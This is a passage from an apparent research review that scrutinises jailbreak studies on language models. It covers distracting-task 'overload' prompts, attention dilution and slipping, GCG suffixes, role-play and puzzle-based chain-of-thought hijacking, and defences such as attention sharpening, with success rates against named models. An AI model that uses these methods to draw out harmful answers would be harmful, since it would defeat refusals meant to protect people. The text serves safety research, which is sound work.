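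t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Quality fell significantly as the load increased (t = 3.12, p = 0.0048). If increasing the load made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur in about 1 in 200 such tests.

A two-sided test with t = 3.12 and p = 0.0048 implies about 24 pairs, which four models and six increases in load would produce. If so, each pair compared two average scores, and four of them compared no load with the lightest load. That first increase may have added the disguise as well as the first job, in which case the test measured the effect of both.

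In the drawing experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to produce a working program even when they only had to decode the disguised request for a drawing, with no other jobs added. On the benchmark questions, GPT-4 gave better answers at the fifth level of load than at the fourth. At the fifth level it had often written out the decoded question just before answering, which may have more than offset the effect of the additional job.

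Smaller models such as Llama-3 8B and Gemini 1.0 Pro did badly from the lightest load onwards. They often explained how to make a cake instead of answering the question they were given, because the instructions used a question about cake as their example. There is good evidence that these prompts make answers worse, but not that the number of tasks is the only reason.

Worse answers also don't necessarily mean fewer refusals. Upadhayay and colleagues treat refusing a harmful question as good performance, so they expect overload to damage refusals along with other kinds of performance. But a refusal is short and easy to write, whereas a useful harmful answer requires the model to understand the question and keep to it. A badly overloaded model might fail to refuse but give an answer that is useless to an attacker, such as instructions for making a cake.

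### A success rate that can only rise

In the other half of the study, Upadhayay and colleagues replaced the ordinary questions with harmful ones. They used 232 questions from an existing set, after removing categories that models answer anyway. Between 75% and 100% of the questions eventually produced an answer that a judge model rated unsafe. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, the range was 49% to 97%. They present the rise in successes from one load to the next as evidence of overload.

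The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question, in five ways in the examples they give, and then disguised the wording. They tried a version at the lightest load and stopped if the judge called the answer unsafe. Otherwise, they tried the next load, and after all six had failed they moved on to another rephrasing. The attack counted as a success if any attempt worked. The reported curve adds up all the successes up to each load, so it could never fall as the load increased.

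A short calculation shows how much of a rise repetition can produce without any effect of load. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 51% after two attempts, 66% after three, 76% after four, 83% after five and 88% after six. A graph of this cumulative rate against load would rise from 30% to 88%, even though every load was equally effective.

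Rephrasing increases the number of attempts further. Five rephrasings and the original question, each tried at six loads, make 36 attempts. Even if each attempt had only a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 84% if the attempts were independent, which is also the rate the researchers reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused a question five times will probably refuse it again. The true chance would therefore level off sooner than this calculation suggests, but more attempts would still raise it.

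The table shows how many of the 232 questions first succeeded at each load, from the lightest (1) to the heaviest (6).

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 213 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 232 | 100% |
| Llama-3 70B | 62 | 73 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 10 | 215 | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 | 115 | 49 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 211 | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 140 | 21 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 207 | 89.2% |
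| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 4 | 195 | 84.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51 | 32 | 71 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 175 | 75.4% |

A constant 30% chance of success at every load would give about 70 successes at the first load, followed by 49, 34, 24, 17 and 12. The counts for Llama-3 70B are similar, apart from the second load. The match proves little, since the actual procedure also involved rephrasings, but it shows that the model's counts can be explained without assuming that the effect grows with load.

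The overload explanation fits Claude 3 Opus less well. The model answered 213 of the 232 questions at the lightest load, so heavier loads could affect only the remaining 19. The lightest prompt added just one small task, but it also disguised the question and, in most cases, rephrased it. If this prompt overloaded the model, it took very little to do so. It seems more likely that the model could read the disguised question but had not learned to refuse it in that form.

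Repetition can't explain all the counts, though. If every load were equally effective, each would bring fewer new successes than the one before, because fewer questions would remain. But on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the new successes rose from 31 to 40 and then to 70. On JailbreakBench, GPT-4 had no successes at the two lightest loads and then 42 at the third. Some prompts therefore worked better than others on these models.

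It is unclear whether the heavier loads worked better because they contained more work. Each load added a different kind of task, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary the order. The task added by the third load may have been particularly effective, regardless of the total amount of work. On the 232 questions, the fifth load produced no new successes with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would be unexpected if refusals weakened steadily as work was added.

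The study would have needed disguised questions without any jobs and plainly worded questions among the jobs to separate the effects of load from those of disguise. The harmless half included a disguise-only condition for the drawings, but the harmful half had none.

### A safety filter and a stronger model

Upadhayay and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 2, a version of the safety classifier mentioned earlier, as a filter on the models' inputs and outputs. It classified every harmful prompt as safe. Llama Guard only classifies a prompt and does none of the tasks in it, so the effort of doing arithmetic can't be why it missed the harmful question. The question's disguise is a more obvious reason, although the surrounding text may also have contributed.

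The filter did better on the models' answers, which were easier to read. Across the six models, it still passed between 15.5% (Claude 3 Opus) and 44.65% (Llama-3 70B) of the answers that the first judge had called unsafe. Some of the answers it passed may have been harmless, since judges often disagreed about the same answers. Either way, a filter on the output would have blocked more than half of the supposedly successful attacks on every model.

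The original prompts failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant model in the study. According to the researchers, it was very good at working out the hidden questions but then refused to answer them. The researchers designed five new prompts by trial and error and got harmful answers to 53 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. As before, a request counted if any attempt succeeded.

We can't tell from the new prompts whether the original tasks were too easy for a more capable model, because the researchers changed both the tasks and the way they disguised the request. Some of the new prompts also asked for the answer in a disguised form, partly to try to get past any additional safeguards. With the first new prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the extra tasks correctly and still refused most of the harmful questions, so it could evidently do both at once.

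Adding a lot of text didn't have a clear effect either. One version put about 61,600 tokens of irrelevant material before the jobs and produced seven new successes. A later version removed all the irrelevant material, gave the model more to write instead, and produced 15. The comparison isn't fair, because each version was tried only on requests that the earlier ones had failed to get answered, but it gives no reason to think that length alone caused the successes.

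Less capable models couldn't follow the new prompts and gave incoherent answers. There seems to be a limit to how much difficulty an attacker can add, because the model must still be able to answer the harmful question after the other tasks.

### High load against low load

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, avoided the problem of a running total by comparing two conditions. They used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Low-load prompts were concise and had a single goal, while high-load prompts were long, had several parts and included redundant background.

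Refusals fell from 21.54% (112 requests) to 4.04% (21) on the smaller model and from 29.23% (152) to 0.58% (3) on the larger one. These differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance, and they don't result from extra attempts. They are stronger evidence than the cumulative curve that adding material to a prompt can reduce refusals.

But the low-load prompts were not plain requests. Besides load, the full attack uses first-person wording that makes the task appear to be the model's own goal, and a template that guides the model's reasoning step by step. Huang and colleagues report the same 4.04% and 0.58% for the full attack as for the high-load condition, and 21.54% and 29.23% for the attack without load. The experiment therefore measured what load added to an attack that already worked fairly well, so it does not show what load does to a plain request.

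The researchers made similar comparisons for the other components, always with the full attack as the more successful condition.

| Component removed | Refusals, 14B model | Refusals, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (full attack) | 4.04% | 0.58% |
| Load | 21.54% | 29.23% |
| First-person wording | 37.50% | 15.77% |
| Guiding template | 42.69% | 16.73% |

Removing the load restored more refusals than removing any other part of the attack on the larger model, but fewer than any other part on the smaller one. In a separate test without the rest of the attack, changing a short prompt from third to first person cut the 14-billion-parameter model's refusals from 96.35% to 11.73%, a drop of about 85 percentage points. Adding the load cut refusals by 17.5 points, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because load had far fewer refusals left to remove. Still, the difference is a reason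 not to assume that load causes most of the drop in refusals in a combined attack.

The two groups probably also differed in more than load. A long prompt with several goals and a lot of background may give the request an innocent-looking purpose, change its wording, or move it to a less prominent place. Any of these changes could reduce refusals even if the model had capacity to spare. Huang and colleagues understandably withheld the prompts that could help an attacker, so other researchers can't check how closely the two groups matched.

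Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful answers. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "unable to assist". By that rule, a model did not refuse if it overlooked the harmful part of a long prompt and did the rest, or if it misunderstood the request, like those that explained how to make a cake. Since a long prompt gives a model more ways to make mistakes, confusion could account for part of the fall in refusals.

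For the full attack, a separate classifier also checked whether the answers were harmful. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the 14-billion-parameter model and 96% of requests to the larger one, so most answers that weren't refusals apparently contained something harmful. The researchers do not give this rate for the attack without load, so we know that load reduced refusals but not how many harmful answers it added.

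### When one easy task is enough

If refusals fail because a model has too much to process, one easy task should make little difference, and the effect should grow as more tasks are added. Tian and Tandon (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, although they are mainly interested in how combining tasks conceals a harmful purpose. They combined each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests with one to five simple language tasks, such as deciding whether a noun is singular or plural. A language model then wrote the request and the added tasks as one natural-sounding query of at most 120 tokens.

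Qwen3-4B gave a harmful answer to 3% of the requests when the researchers sent them alone, and to 86% when they added one task. Adding up to four more tasks raised the rate only to 96%. A grammar task of a sentence or two is very little work for a model that can write essays, so the increase from 3% to 86% is hard to attribute to overload.

Repeated attempts account for some of the increase from 3% to 86%. Each plain request got one attempt, but each request with one added task got 20 and counted as a success if any of them worked. At 3% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have a 46% chance of at least one success. Reaching 86% requires a success rate of roughly 9% per attempt, so a single query with an added task was perhaps three times as effective as a plain request. That is a real difference if the attempts were roughly independent, but it is much smaller than the one between 3%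 and 86%. Tian and Tandon point out that the cumulative rate can't fall and that the number of attempts grows with the number of tasks.

The rewriting could explain the remaining difference. Queries that combined a harmful request with a language exercise often presented both as academic work, which gave the request a respectable purpose. Some also softened the original request. These changes disguise a request much as a virtual scenario does, and they take only a few words.

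One comparison kept the tasks fixed and changed the wording by having a second, smaller language model write queries from the same combinations of requests and tasks. Against a version of Qwen3-4B with different safety-relevant training, the original queries succeeded for 73% of the requests and the second model's queries for 57%. Both sets of queries involved nearly the same amount of work, so the wording probably caused the 16-point gap. The gap was one point on two other models, where almost every request succeeded anyway.

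Adding tasks also made the answers less useful to an attacker on average. Another judge model scored how fully each answer carried out the original request, from 0 to 1. The average score fell on all six models when the researchers added one task, for instance from 0.105 to 0.092 on Qwen3-4B and from 0.233 to 0.106 on Mistral 7B. On four of them it kept falling as the number of tasks grew. These averages include failed attempts, so the successful answers may have been as complete as before. The researchers also cut off every answer at 512 tokens, so translations and grammar tasks left fewer tokens for the harmful request.

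## How a request loses its share of the model's attention

The simplest explanation of why distracting tasks might work is that when a harmful request is only a small part of a prompt, little of the information that reaches the start of the answer may come from it. A formula shows how added text can reduce the request's share of attention, but only experiments can show whether the reduction is large in real prompts and whether it is why models comply.

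### From scores to shares

An attention head scores every token it can draw on. The token where the head is collecting information supplies a list of numbers called the query, and each token up to that point supplies a list called the key. If q is the query, kᵢ the key of token i, and d the length of both lists, the score is

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

The head then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

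wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to one. If R is the set of tokens in the harmful request, its attention share is

A = Σ wᵢ, summed over the tokens in R

Only the differences between scores affect the weights, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A token that scores 3 higher than another gets e³ (about 20) times as much weight.

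Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each scoring 3 above every other token in the prompt, and there are 400 other tokens. If each ordinary token counts as one unit of weight, the request has 20 × e³ ≈ 402 units and the rest of the prompt has 400, so the request's share is about 50%. With 40,000 other tokens and the same scores, the request still has 402 units, but the total is now about 40,400, so its share is about 1%.

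To keep 50% of the attention among 40,000 tokens, the request would need an advantage g that satisfies 20 × e^g = 40,000, so g = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6.

| Other tokens | Share with an advantage of 3 | Advantage needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 40,000 | 1% | 7.6 |

Each tenfold increase in the other text raises the necessary advantage by ln 10, or about 2.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth and shows that it comes from softmax in particular. Softmax gives every token some weight, and thousands of tiny weights add up. Under certain conditions, an alternative function that can set low weights to exactly zero keeps the important tokens' share roughly constant at any length.

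A short passage can also reduce a request's share. If the prompt with 400 ordinary tokens gains 20 tokens that each score 5 higher than those, the new tokens have 20 × 148 ≈ 2,970 units, and the request's share drops from 50% to about 11%. The same drop would take nearly 3,000 additional ordinary tokens. The length of a distracting task is therefore a poor guide to how much attention it takes.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

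The example gives all the ordinary tokens the same score and fixes the request's advantage. Real heads score tokens by their content. One head might give thousands of padding tokens almost no weight, while another might give the request almost none even in a short prompt. Some heads put most of their weight on one part of the input. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found a head in each of three open models that placed, on average, between 59% and 79% of its weight on the system prompt while the model wrote its answer.

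Training can also produce heads that keep a strong preference over long distances. If the request's advantage in the example were 12, the request would keep about 99% of the weight even with 40,000 other tokens. Dilution is a problem only for heads whose preference is too weak for the length of the prompt.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that no head can hold out forever. If the scores always lie between m and M, no exponential is larger than e^M, and the sum of n of them is at least n × e^m. So no single weight can exceed

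e^(M − m) / n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary do have such limits, so attention must eventually spread out. But "eventually" can be a very long way off. If the scores can differ by as much as 20, the limit on a single weight drops below 100% only when the prompt has more than 485 million tokens. The theorem can't tell us whether a few pages of arithmetic are enough to hide a request.

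Work on very long inputs suggests that dilution causes problems in practice. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in huge collections to dilution, and tests a remedy that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that attention in long contexts tends to spread out or settle on recent text unless an obvious keyword or cue marks the distant passage. A plainly worded harmful request among sums and town names might well be such a cue, since safety training teaches the model to pick it out.

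A head's output may stay much the same even when a request loses much of its attention weight. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) makes this point about a simple memory task. If the other tokens add almost nothing to the head's output, a request with 1% of the weight produces a weaker version of the same output, and the model can restore its strength when it rescales its activations between steps. Dilution does harm when the other tokens also contribute to the output.

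Many successful jailbreaks are also too short for dilution by length to matter much. Tian and Tandon's queries, which hid a request among simple language tasks, had at most 120 tokens. If the request took up 20 of those tokens and they had the same advantage of 3, it would keep 80% of the weight. Any large loss of attention in a prompt this short would have to come from the content of the other words or from changes to the request itself.

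### Attention Slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how a request's share of the model's attention changes during real attacks. They tested 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), using three families of attack. GCG appends a string of characters found by computer search, AutoDAN refines a natural-language template around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking precedes the request with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions.

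For each head, the researchers added up the weight on the request's tokens at the moment when the model was about to write its first word. They then divided the total by the same head's total for the request alone:

attention rate = share with the attack text / share without it

A rate of 1 means that the attack text has not reduced the request's share of the model's attention. At 0.3, the request has kept 30% of its original share.

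Hu and colleagues first followed GCG from the start of its search to the end. On Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3, and it also fell clearly on the other three models. They call this drop "attention slipping".

The string had 60 tokens throughout the search, so its length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The search replaced tokens with others that drew more weight, like the 20 high-scoring tokens in the arithmetic example. This is good evidence that the content of added text can take attention from a request, but we can learn little from it about the effect of length alone.

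The attention rate also has limits as a measure. Because it is a ratio, 0.3 could mean a drop from 60% of a head's weight to 18%, or from 1% to 0.3%, and the second would hardly matter. The median counts every head equally, including the many that may have nothing to do with refusal. In the experiment by Arditi and colleagues described earlier, eight heads normally contributed most to the refusal direction, so a median over all heads might not show a change in those eight.

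AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking don't produce a clear series of prompts from failure to success, so the researchers created one by masking finished attacks. They replaced random parts of the text around the request with the letter "x", masking all of it, then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and none. As they restored more of the text, the attacks succeeded more often and the request's attention rate fell. GCG showed the same pattern.

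Masking is a reasonable way to hold length roughly constant, since a placeholder replaces each masked token, but it removes meaning along with competition for attention. A role-play template with half its words replaced by "x" is no longer much of a role-play. Restoring the words would make the fiction more convincing even if the request's share of attention stayed the same. We would then expect success to rise and attention to the request to fall together, because both depend on how much of the template is present.

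The same problem affects another result. Hu and colleagues tested two existing defences that alter parts of the prompt, and found that stronger alterations made GCG less successful and brought attention back to the request. Altering the attack string also removes any other effects it had, so the shift in attention may not explain the drop in success.

None of the three attacks surrounds a request with unrelated work. AutoDAN is the closest to a virtual scenario. Many-shot jailbreaking uses invented conversations as examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Attention slipping may well occur with distracting tasks too, but this experiment didn't test them.

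### Sharpening attention

A stronger test is to change the attention itself. Hu and colleagues did this with "attention sharpening", which divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a number T below 1 before computing the weights:

w′ᵢ = P × exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

P is the total weight the head would have given the prompt anyway, so only the division of weight within the prompt changes. At T = 0.4, every difference between scores becomes 2.5 times as large.

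In the example with 40,000 ordinary tokens, sharpening increases the request's advantage from 3 to 7.5 and its share from 1% to about 47%, which almost completely undoes the dilution. In the example with 20 high-scoring tokens, sharpening increases their lead over the request from 2 to 5, and the request's share falls from 11% to less than 1%. Whether sharpening helps the request depends on which part of the prompt had the higher scores to begin with.

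The researchers tested sharpening on four kinds of successful attack, including one in which a second model writes and revises the prompt. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. To check ordinary usefulness, they gave the models the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval and recorded how often GPT-4 rated each model's answer above an older OpenAI model's (the win rate).

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without sharpening | Win rate with sharpening |
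|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

The attack success rate without sharpening was 100% on every model, because the test set contained only prompts that had already worked. Sharpening therefore stopped about half of the attacks, and it lowered the win rate by about 2.4 points. Some of the drop in attack success could be due to chance if the 100% comes from the original successes rather than a new attempt, since a prompt that worked once may fail on a second try.

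In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers reran the GCG search with sharpening already on, so that the search could adapt to the defence. The average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Qwen2.5, where the rate fell from 63% to 11%, accounts for 13 points of the 19-point drop in the average at T = 0.2. On Llama-3.1, which already resisted the attack, the rate fell only from 11% to 9%. The lower value of T also reduced ordinary usefulness more.

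It would be natural to conclude that sharpening works because it gives the request its attention back. Hu and colleagues are more careful. They offer two reasons why it could work, and the two are opposites. If the extra weight goes to the request, the model may notice the harm and refuse. If it goes to the surrounding text instead, the model may lose track of the request altogether and write something on the surrounding topic. (The paper's wording is "on-topic harmful responses", but presumably "harmless" was meant, since a harmful answer wouldn't stop the attack.)

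The second possibility complicates the lost-attention explanation because it means that taking even more attention away from a request can make a jailbreak fail. It is plausible because the smaller models that gave cake instructions under load also seem to have lost track of the question. An attack that worked by obscuring the request would have to obscure it for whatever produces refusals but not for whatever produces answers.

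The fall in the success rate doesn't show which of the two happened, because the classifier sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, and both refusals and irrelevant answers counted as safe. One could tell them apart by reading the safe answers and checking whether the request's share of attention had risen in the prompts that led to refusals. Putting harmless requests inside the same attack text would also help. If sharpened models answered those less often too, sharpening would be disrupting how they handle complicated prompts in general, an effect the AlpacaEval instructions might not reveal.

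### Attention compared across attacks

In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether attacks that draw more attention away from a request also succeed more often. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 on AdvBench. They treated the verbs and nouns in a request as its "sensitive words" and averaged the attention on these words over all layers, heads and generation steps.

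The table gives this average for five existing attacks, with the success rate as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Attention, 7B | Success, 7B | Attention, 13B | Success, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 12% | 0.0092 | 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 23% | 0.0091 | 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 28% | 0.0085 | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 43% | 0.0072 | 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 65% | 0.0048 | 86% |

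On the smaller model, ranking the attacks by attention gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by success. On the larger one, only TAP and DeepInception are out of order, by two points. This pattern rests on only five attacks and two closely related models. Some of the numbers are also uncertain, since the paper gives ReNeLLM's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model as 64.2% in one table and 84.2% in another.

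The five attacks differ in other ways besides how much attention they divert. ReNeLLM's rewording, for instance, may leave fewer recognisably harmful words in the request. A heavily disguised request could score low on attention to sensitive words and also be hard to recognise as harmful, without the first causing the second.

The measure itself may exaggerate the pattern. Pu and colleagues divide the total attention by a factor that depends partly on the number of tokens. If that count covers the whole prompt, a longer prompt scores lower even when the model gives the sensitive words the same share of its attention. Comparing successful and failed prompts of equal length from a single attack could avoid both problems.

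Another result in the same paper suggests that the meaning of added text matters more than its amount. A defence that only reminds the model to behave responsibly cut the average success rate of nine attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 3.4%. Pu and colleagues' own defence, which measures how widely attention is spread and adds a warning to suspicious prompts, cut it to 1.7%. Both defences put more text around the request, which should slightly dilute its share of attention, yet refusals became far more common. The warning may also direct attention to the harmful part of a prompt, since it tells the model to look for one.

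### Does the loss of attention cause compliance?

Attention slipping and the comparison of five attacks both show attention to the request and refusals falling together. The loss of attention may cause the model to comply, or the attack text may separately draw attention to itself and push the model towards an answer. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell these explanations apart.

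The strongest intervention so far comes from Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They studied GCG strings, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, and focused on the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to the fixed template that marks the end of the user's message. When they blocked those tokens from attending to the appended string in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking the string's influence on the words of the answer only occasionally stopped them.

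They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, copying the output of the attention heads at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So the information that passes through attention at these tokens is necessary for these jailbreaks and usually sufficient.

This shows that attention is part of the cause, at least for GCG, but not whether the attack works because the request loses attention or because the string adds information. Blocking a passage sets its scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight goes to the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, blocking the 20 high-scoring tokens would raise the request's share from 11% back to 50%. The model would then get more information from the request and none from the string, and either change could restore the refusal.

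In a further experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues shrank the highest-weighted 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to a tenth of their size. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2 2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1 8B, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 points. The shrinking took place after the softmax, so it gave no weight back to the request. The drop in attack success is therefore some evidence that the string's contribution mattered in its own right. However, the request did become stronger relative to the string, and later rescaling could have amplified it.

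It's doubtful how much of this applies to stories and tasks. The researchers compared GCG strings with other text in the same position, including random words, a historical fact and a handwritten jailbreak instruction. The GCG strings contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last template token as any other kind of text, including the handwritten instruction. Text in ordinary language evidently doesn't dominate attention as much. If it still gets past refusals, it may work some other way.

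Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the effect to particular attention heads in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They measured how much each head pushed the model along the refusal direction, using requests that the models refused when asked plainly but answered under attack. Only 378 pairs on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 met this condition, out of about 10,000 attack samples. On each model, about 20 heads, mostly in early layers, pushed less towards refusal under attack, and a similar number, mostly in middle layers, pushed more. Another 43 heads on Llama-2 and 80 on Llama-3 stayed about the same.

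To check whether the weakened heads mattered, Yin and colleagues changed them directly to suppress refusal, with no attack in the prompt. Changing eight heads raised compliance with harmful requests from about zero to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2, while changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few of these heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals, although the researchers don't claim that real attacks work only in this way.

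They then divided each head's output between the request's tokens and those of the attack text, on a scale where zero is the average for harmless prompts. In the weakened heads, the attack text's contribution had a median of about −1.5 standard deviations. Neutral padding could not have this effect, because it can only shrink a head's signal towards the harmless average, not lower the signal below it. The request's own tokens contributed close to zero. They may have received too little weight to contribute more, so dilution could also have helped weaken the signal.

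The model's middle layers also contained clear signs that the request was harmful, even when the attack succeeded. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses such signs. On one set of attacks against Gemma 2B, it scored 0.976 out of 1 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. Because the detector relies on information from inside the model, the model must still have been processing the request.

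*HARC* (2026) found something similar for DAN, a well-known role-play jailbreak. While the model read the prompt, DAN lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Another attack, PAIR, lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, and an attack that presents requests as programming tasks lowered both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong again once the model was writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it. One mechanism is unlikely to explain all three patterns. Loss of attention fits the programming attack best, since that attack produced activations much like those for harmless prompts, but a good disguise would have the same effect.

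*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes "refusal dilution" in reasoning models. At the start of a harmful answer, most of the attention was on earlier harmless reasoning. This again shows where the attention went, but not what effect it had.

Switching off an attention head, a common way to test whether it matters, can be misleading. Srivastava and Panda found that refusals almost always survive the removal of safety-related heads but can fail when the attention of such heads is misdirected. In their explanation, other parts of the model make up for a missing head, but a misdirected head keeps passing on information from the wrong place. If so, a model can have plenty of spare capacity and still fail to refuse. The finding comes from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one of which, Gemma 2 9B, almost always kept refusing. The researchers chose the heads by their attention to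 the system prompt, so it is unclear whether heads that attend to the harmful request behave the same way.

For distracting tasks, a more direct test would leave the prompt alone and change only how much weight the relevant heads give to the request. With the bread question placed among ten long additions, researchers could restore the question's original share of attention in those heads while holding the contribution from the additions constant. If the model then refused, the loss of attention would be a cause of the failure. If it still gave the recipe, the additions would have to be causing the failure in some other way.

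## Long inputs and long reasoning before the request

A reasoning model can write most of the distracting text itself. If a prompt puts a hard logic puzzle before the question about baking a loaf, the bread model may write tens of thousands of tokens about the puzzle before it gets to the question. The request is then a tiny part of the context, even though the user typed perhaps a page.

A longer reasoning trace may make a refusal less likely by reducing the model's attention to the request, or more likely by giving the model room to recognize that it should refuse. Researchers have reported both effects. They disagree in much the same way about long documents, where the user supplies the extra text.

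### The puzzle attack

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* makes the main case that long reasoning weakens refusals ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace). Its pilot experiment tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful instructions from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% of the instructions when its reasoning was cut to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step at greater length.

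The pilot had no puzzle, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request itself, and unrelated work can't explain the rise. The prompt also changed in the longest condition, and telling a model to work through a task carefully is partly telling it to do the task. s1-32B's refusals were already weak, since it complied with half of the requests when it reasoned normally.

The attack places harmless puzzle-solving before a harmful request. A second model wrote the prompts and repeatedly revised them based on the target's replies. The researchers tested the attack on 100 HarmBench requests and reran three earlier attacks on reasoning models for comparison.

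| Model | Best of three earlier attacks | Puzzle attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded on every request with four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. All these models date from 2025, and the researchers sent their prompts and logs to the main developers before publishing, so current models may respond differently.

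Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own. The researchers acknowledge that automated judges can overcount or undercount refusals. Still, the puzzle attack clearly did much better than the earlier attacks under the same judging rules. This comparison does not show whether it did better because the puzzles made the models reason for so long.

### The refusal signal in a long trace

The researchers studied Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, to find out what long reasoning does inside a model. They computed a refusal direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, choosing the one at layer 25. Removing it raised compliance with JailbreakBench's harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore affects refusal in this reasoning model about as strongly as in the older chat models.

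They then measured how much of the refusal signal was present at a given token:

R = h · v

where h is the activation at that token and v is the refusal direction scaled to length one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the direction was (1, 0), an activation of (4.5, 3) has R = 4.5, and one of (2, 3) has R = 2.

For this test, the researchers placed the same puzzle before every request. They had the model write a 47,000-token trace solving the puzzle, then made shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens, by cutting out the middle. Some requests were harmless, some were plainly harmful, and some were harmful requests wrapped in the DAN role-play prompt.

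The signal was close to zero up to about layer 15 at every trace length. In the late layers, the signal for both kinds of harmful request fell as the trace grew, while the signal for harmless requests hardly changed. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a weaker version of the same pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This is better evidence for an effect of length than the attack success rates are, because the prompt and the end of the trace were the same at every length. The cuts came from the middle of the trace, so they changed how much puzzle-solving came before the ending. They also made the trace less coherent, since one with most of its middle missing no longer follows an argument.

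However, the researchers measured the refusal signal at the end of the puzzle-solving. In the full run, the model then analysed the request before answering. A model in the middle of a puzzle isn't about to write a refusal, so a weak signal there doesn't necessarily mean that it will comply. The signal could recover once the model turns to the request. Ruling that out would require measuring the signal again after the analysis and recording how often the model refused at each length.

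### Where the attention went

The researchers call the weakening "refusal dilution". They propose that harmful tokens strengthen the refusal signal and harmless ones weaken it, so a long enough stretch of harmless reasoning pushes the signal below the level needed for a refusal. To test the role of attention, they computed, for each head,

attention ratio = weight on the harmful request / weight on the puzzle's text in the prompt

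As the trace grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158. In a single head, that would mean the request's share of the weight on these two passages fell from 16.0% to 13.6%.

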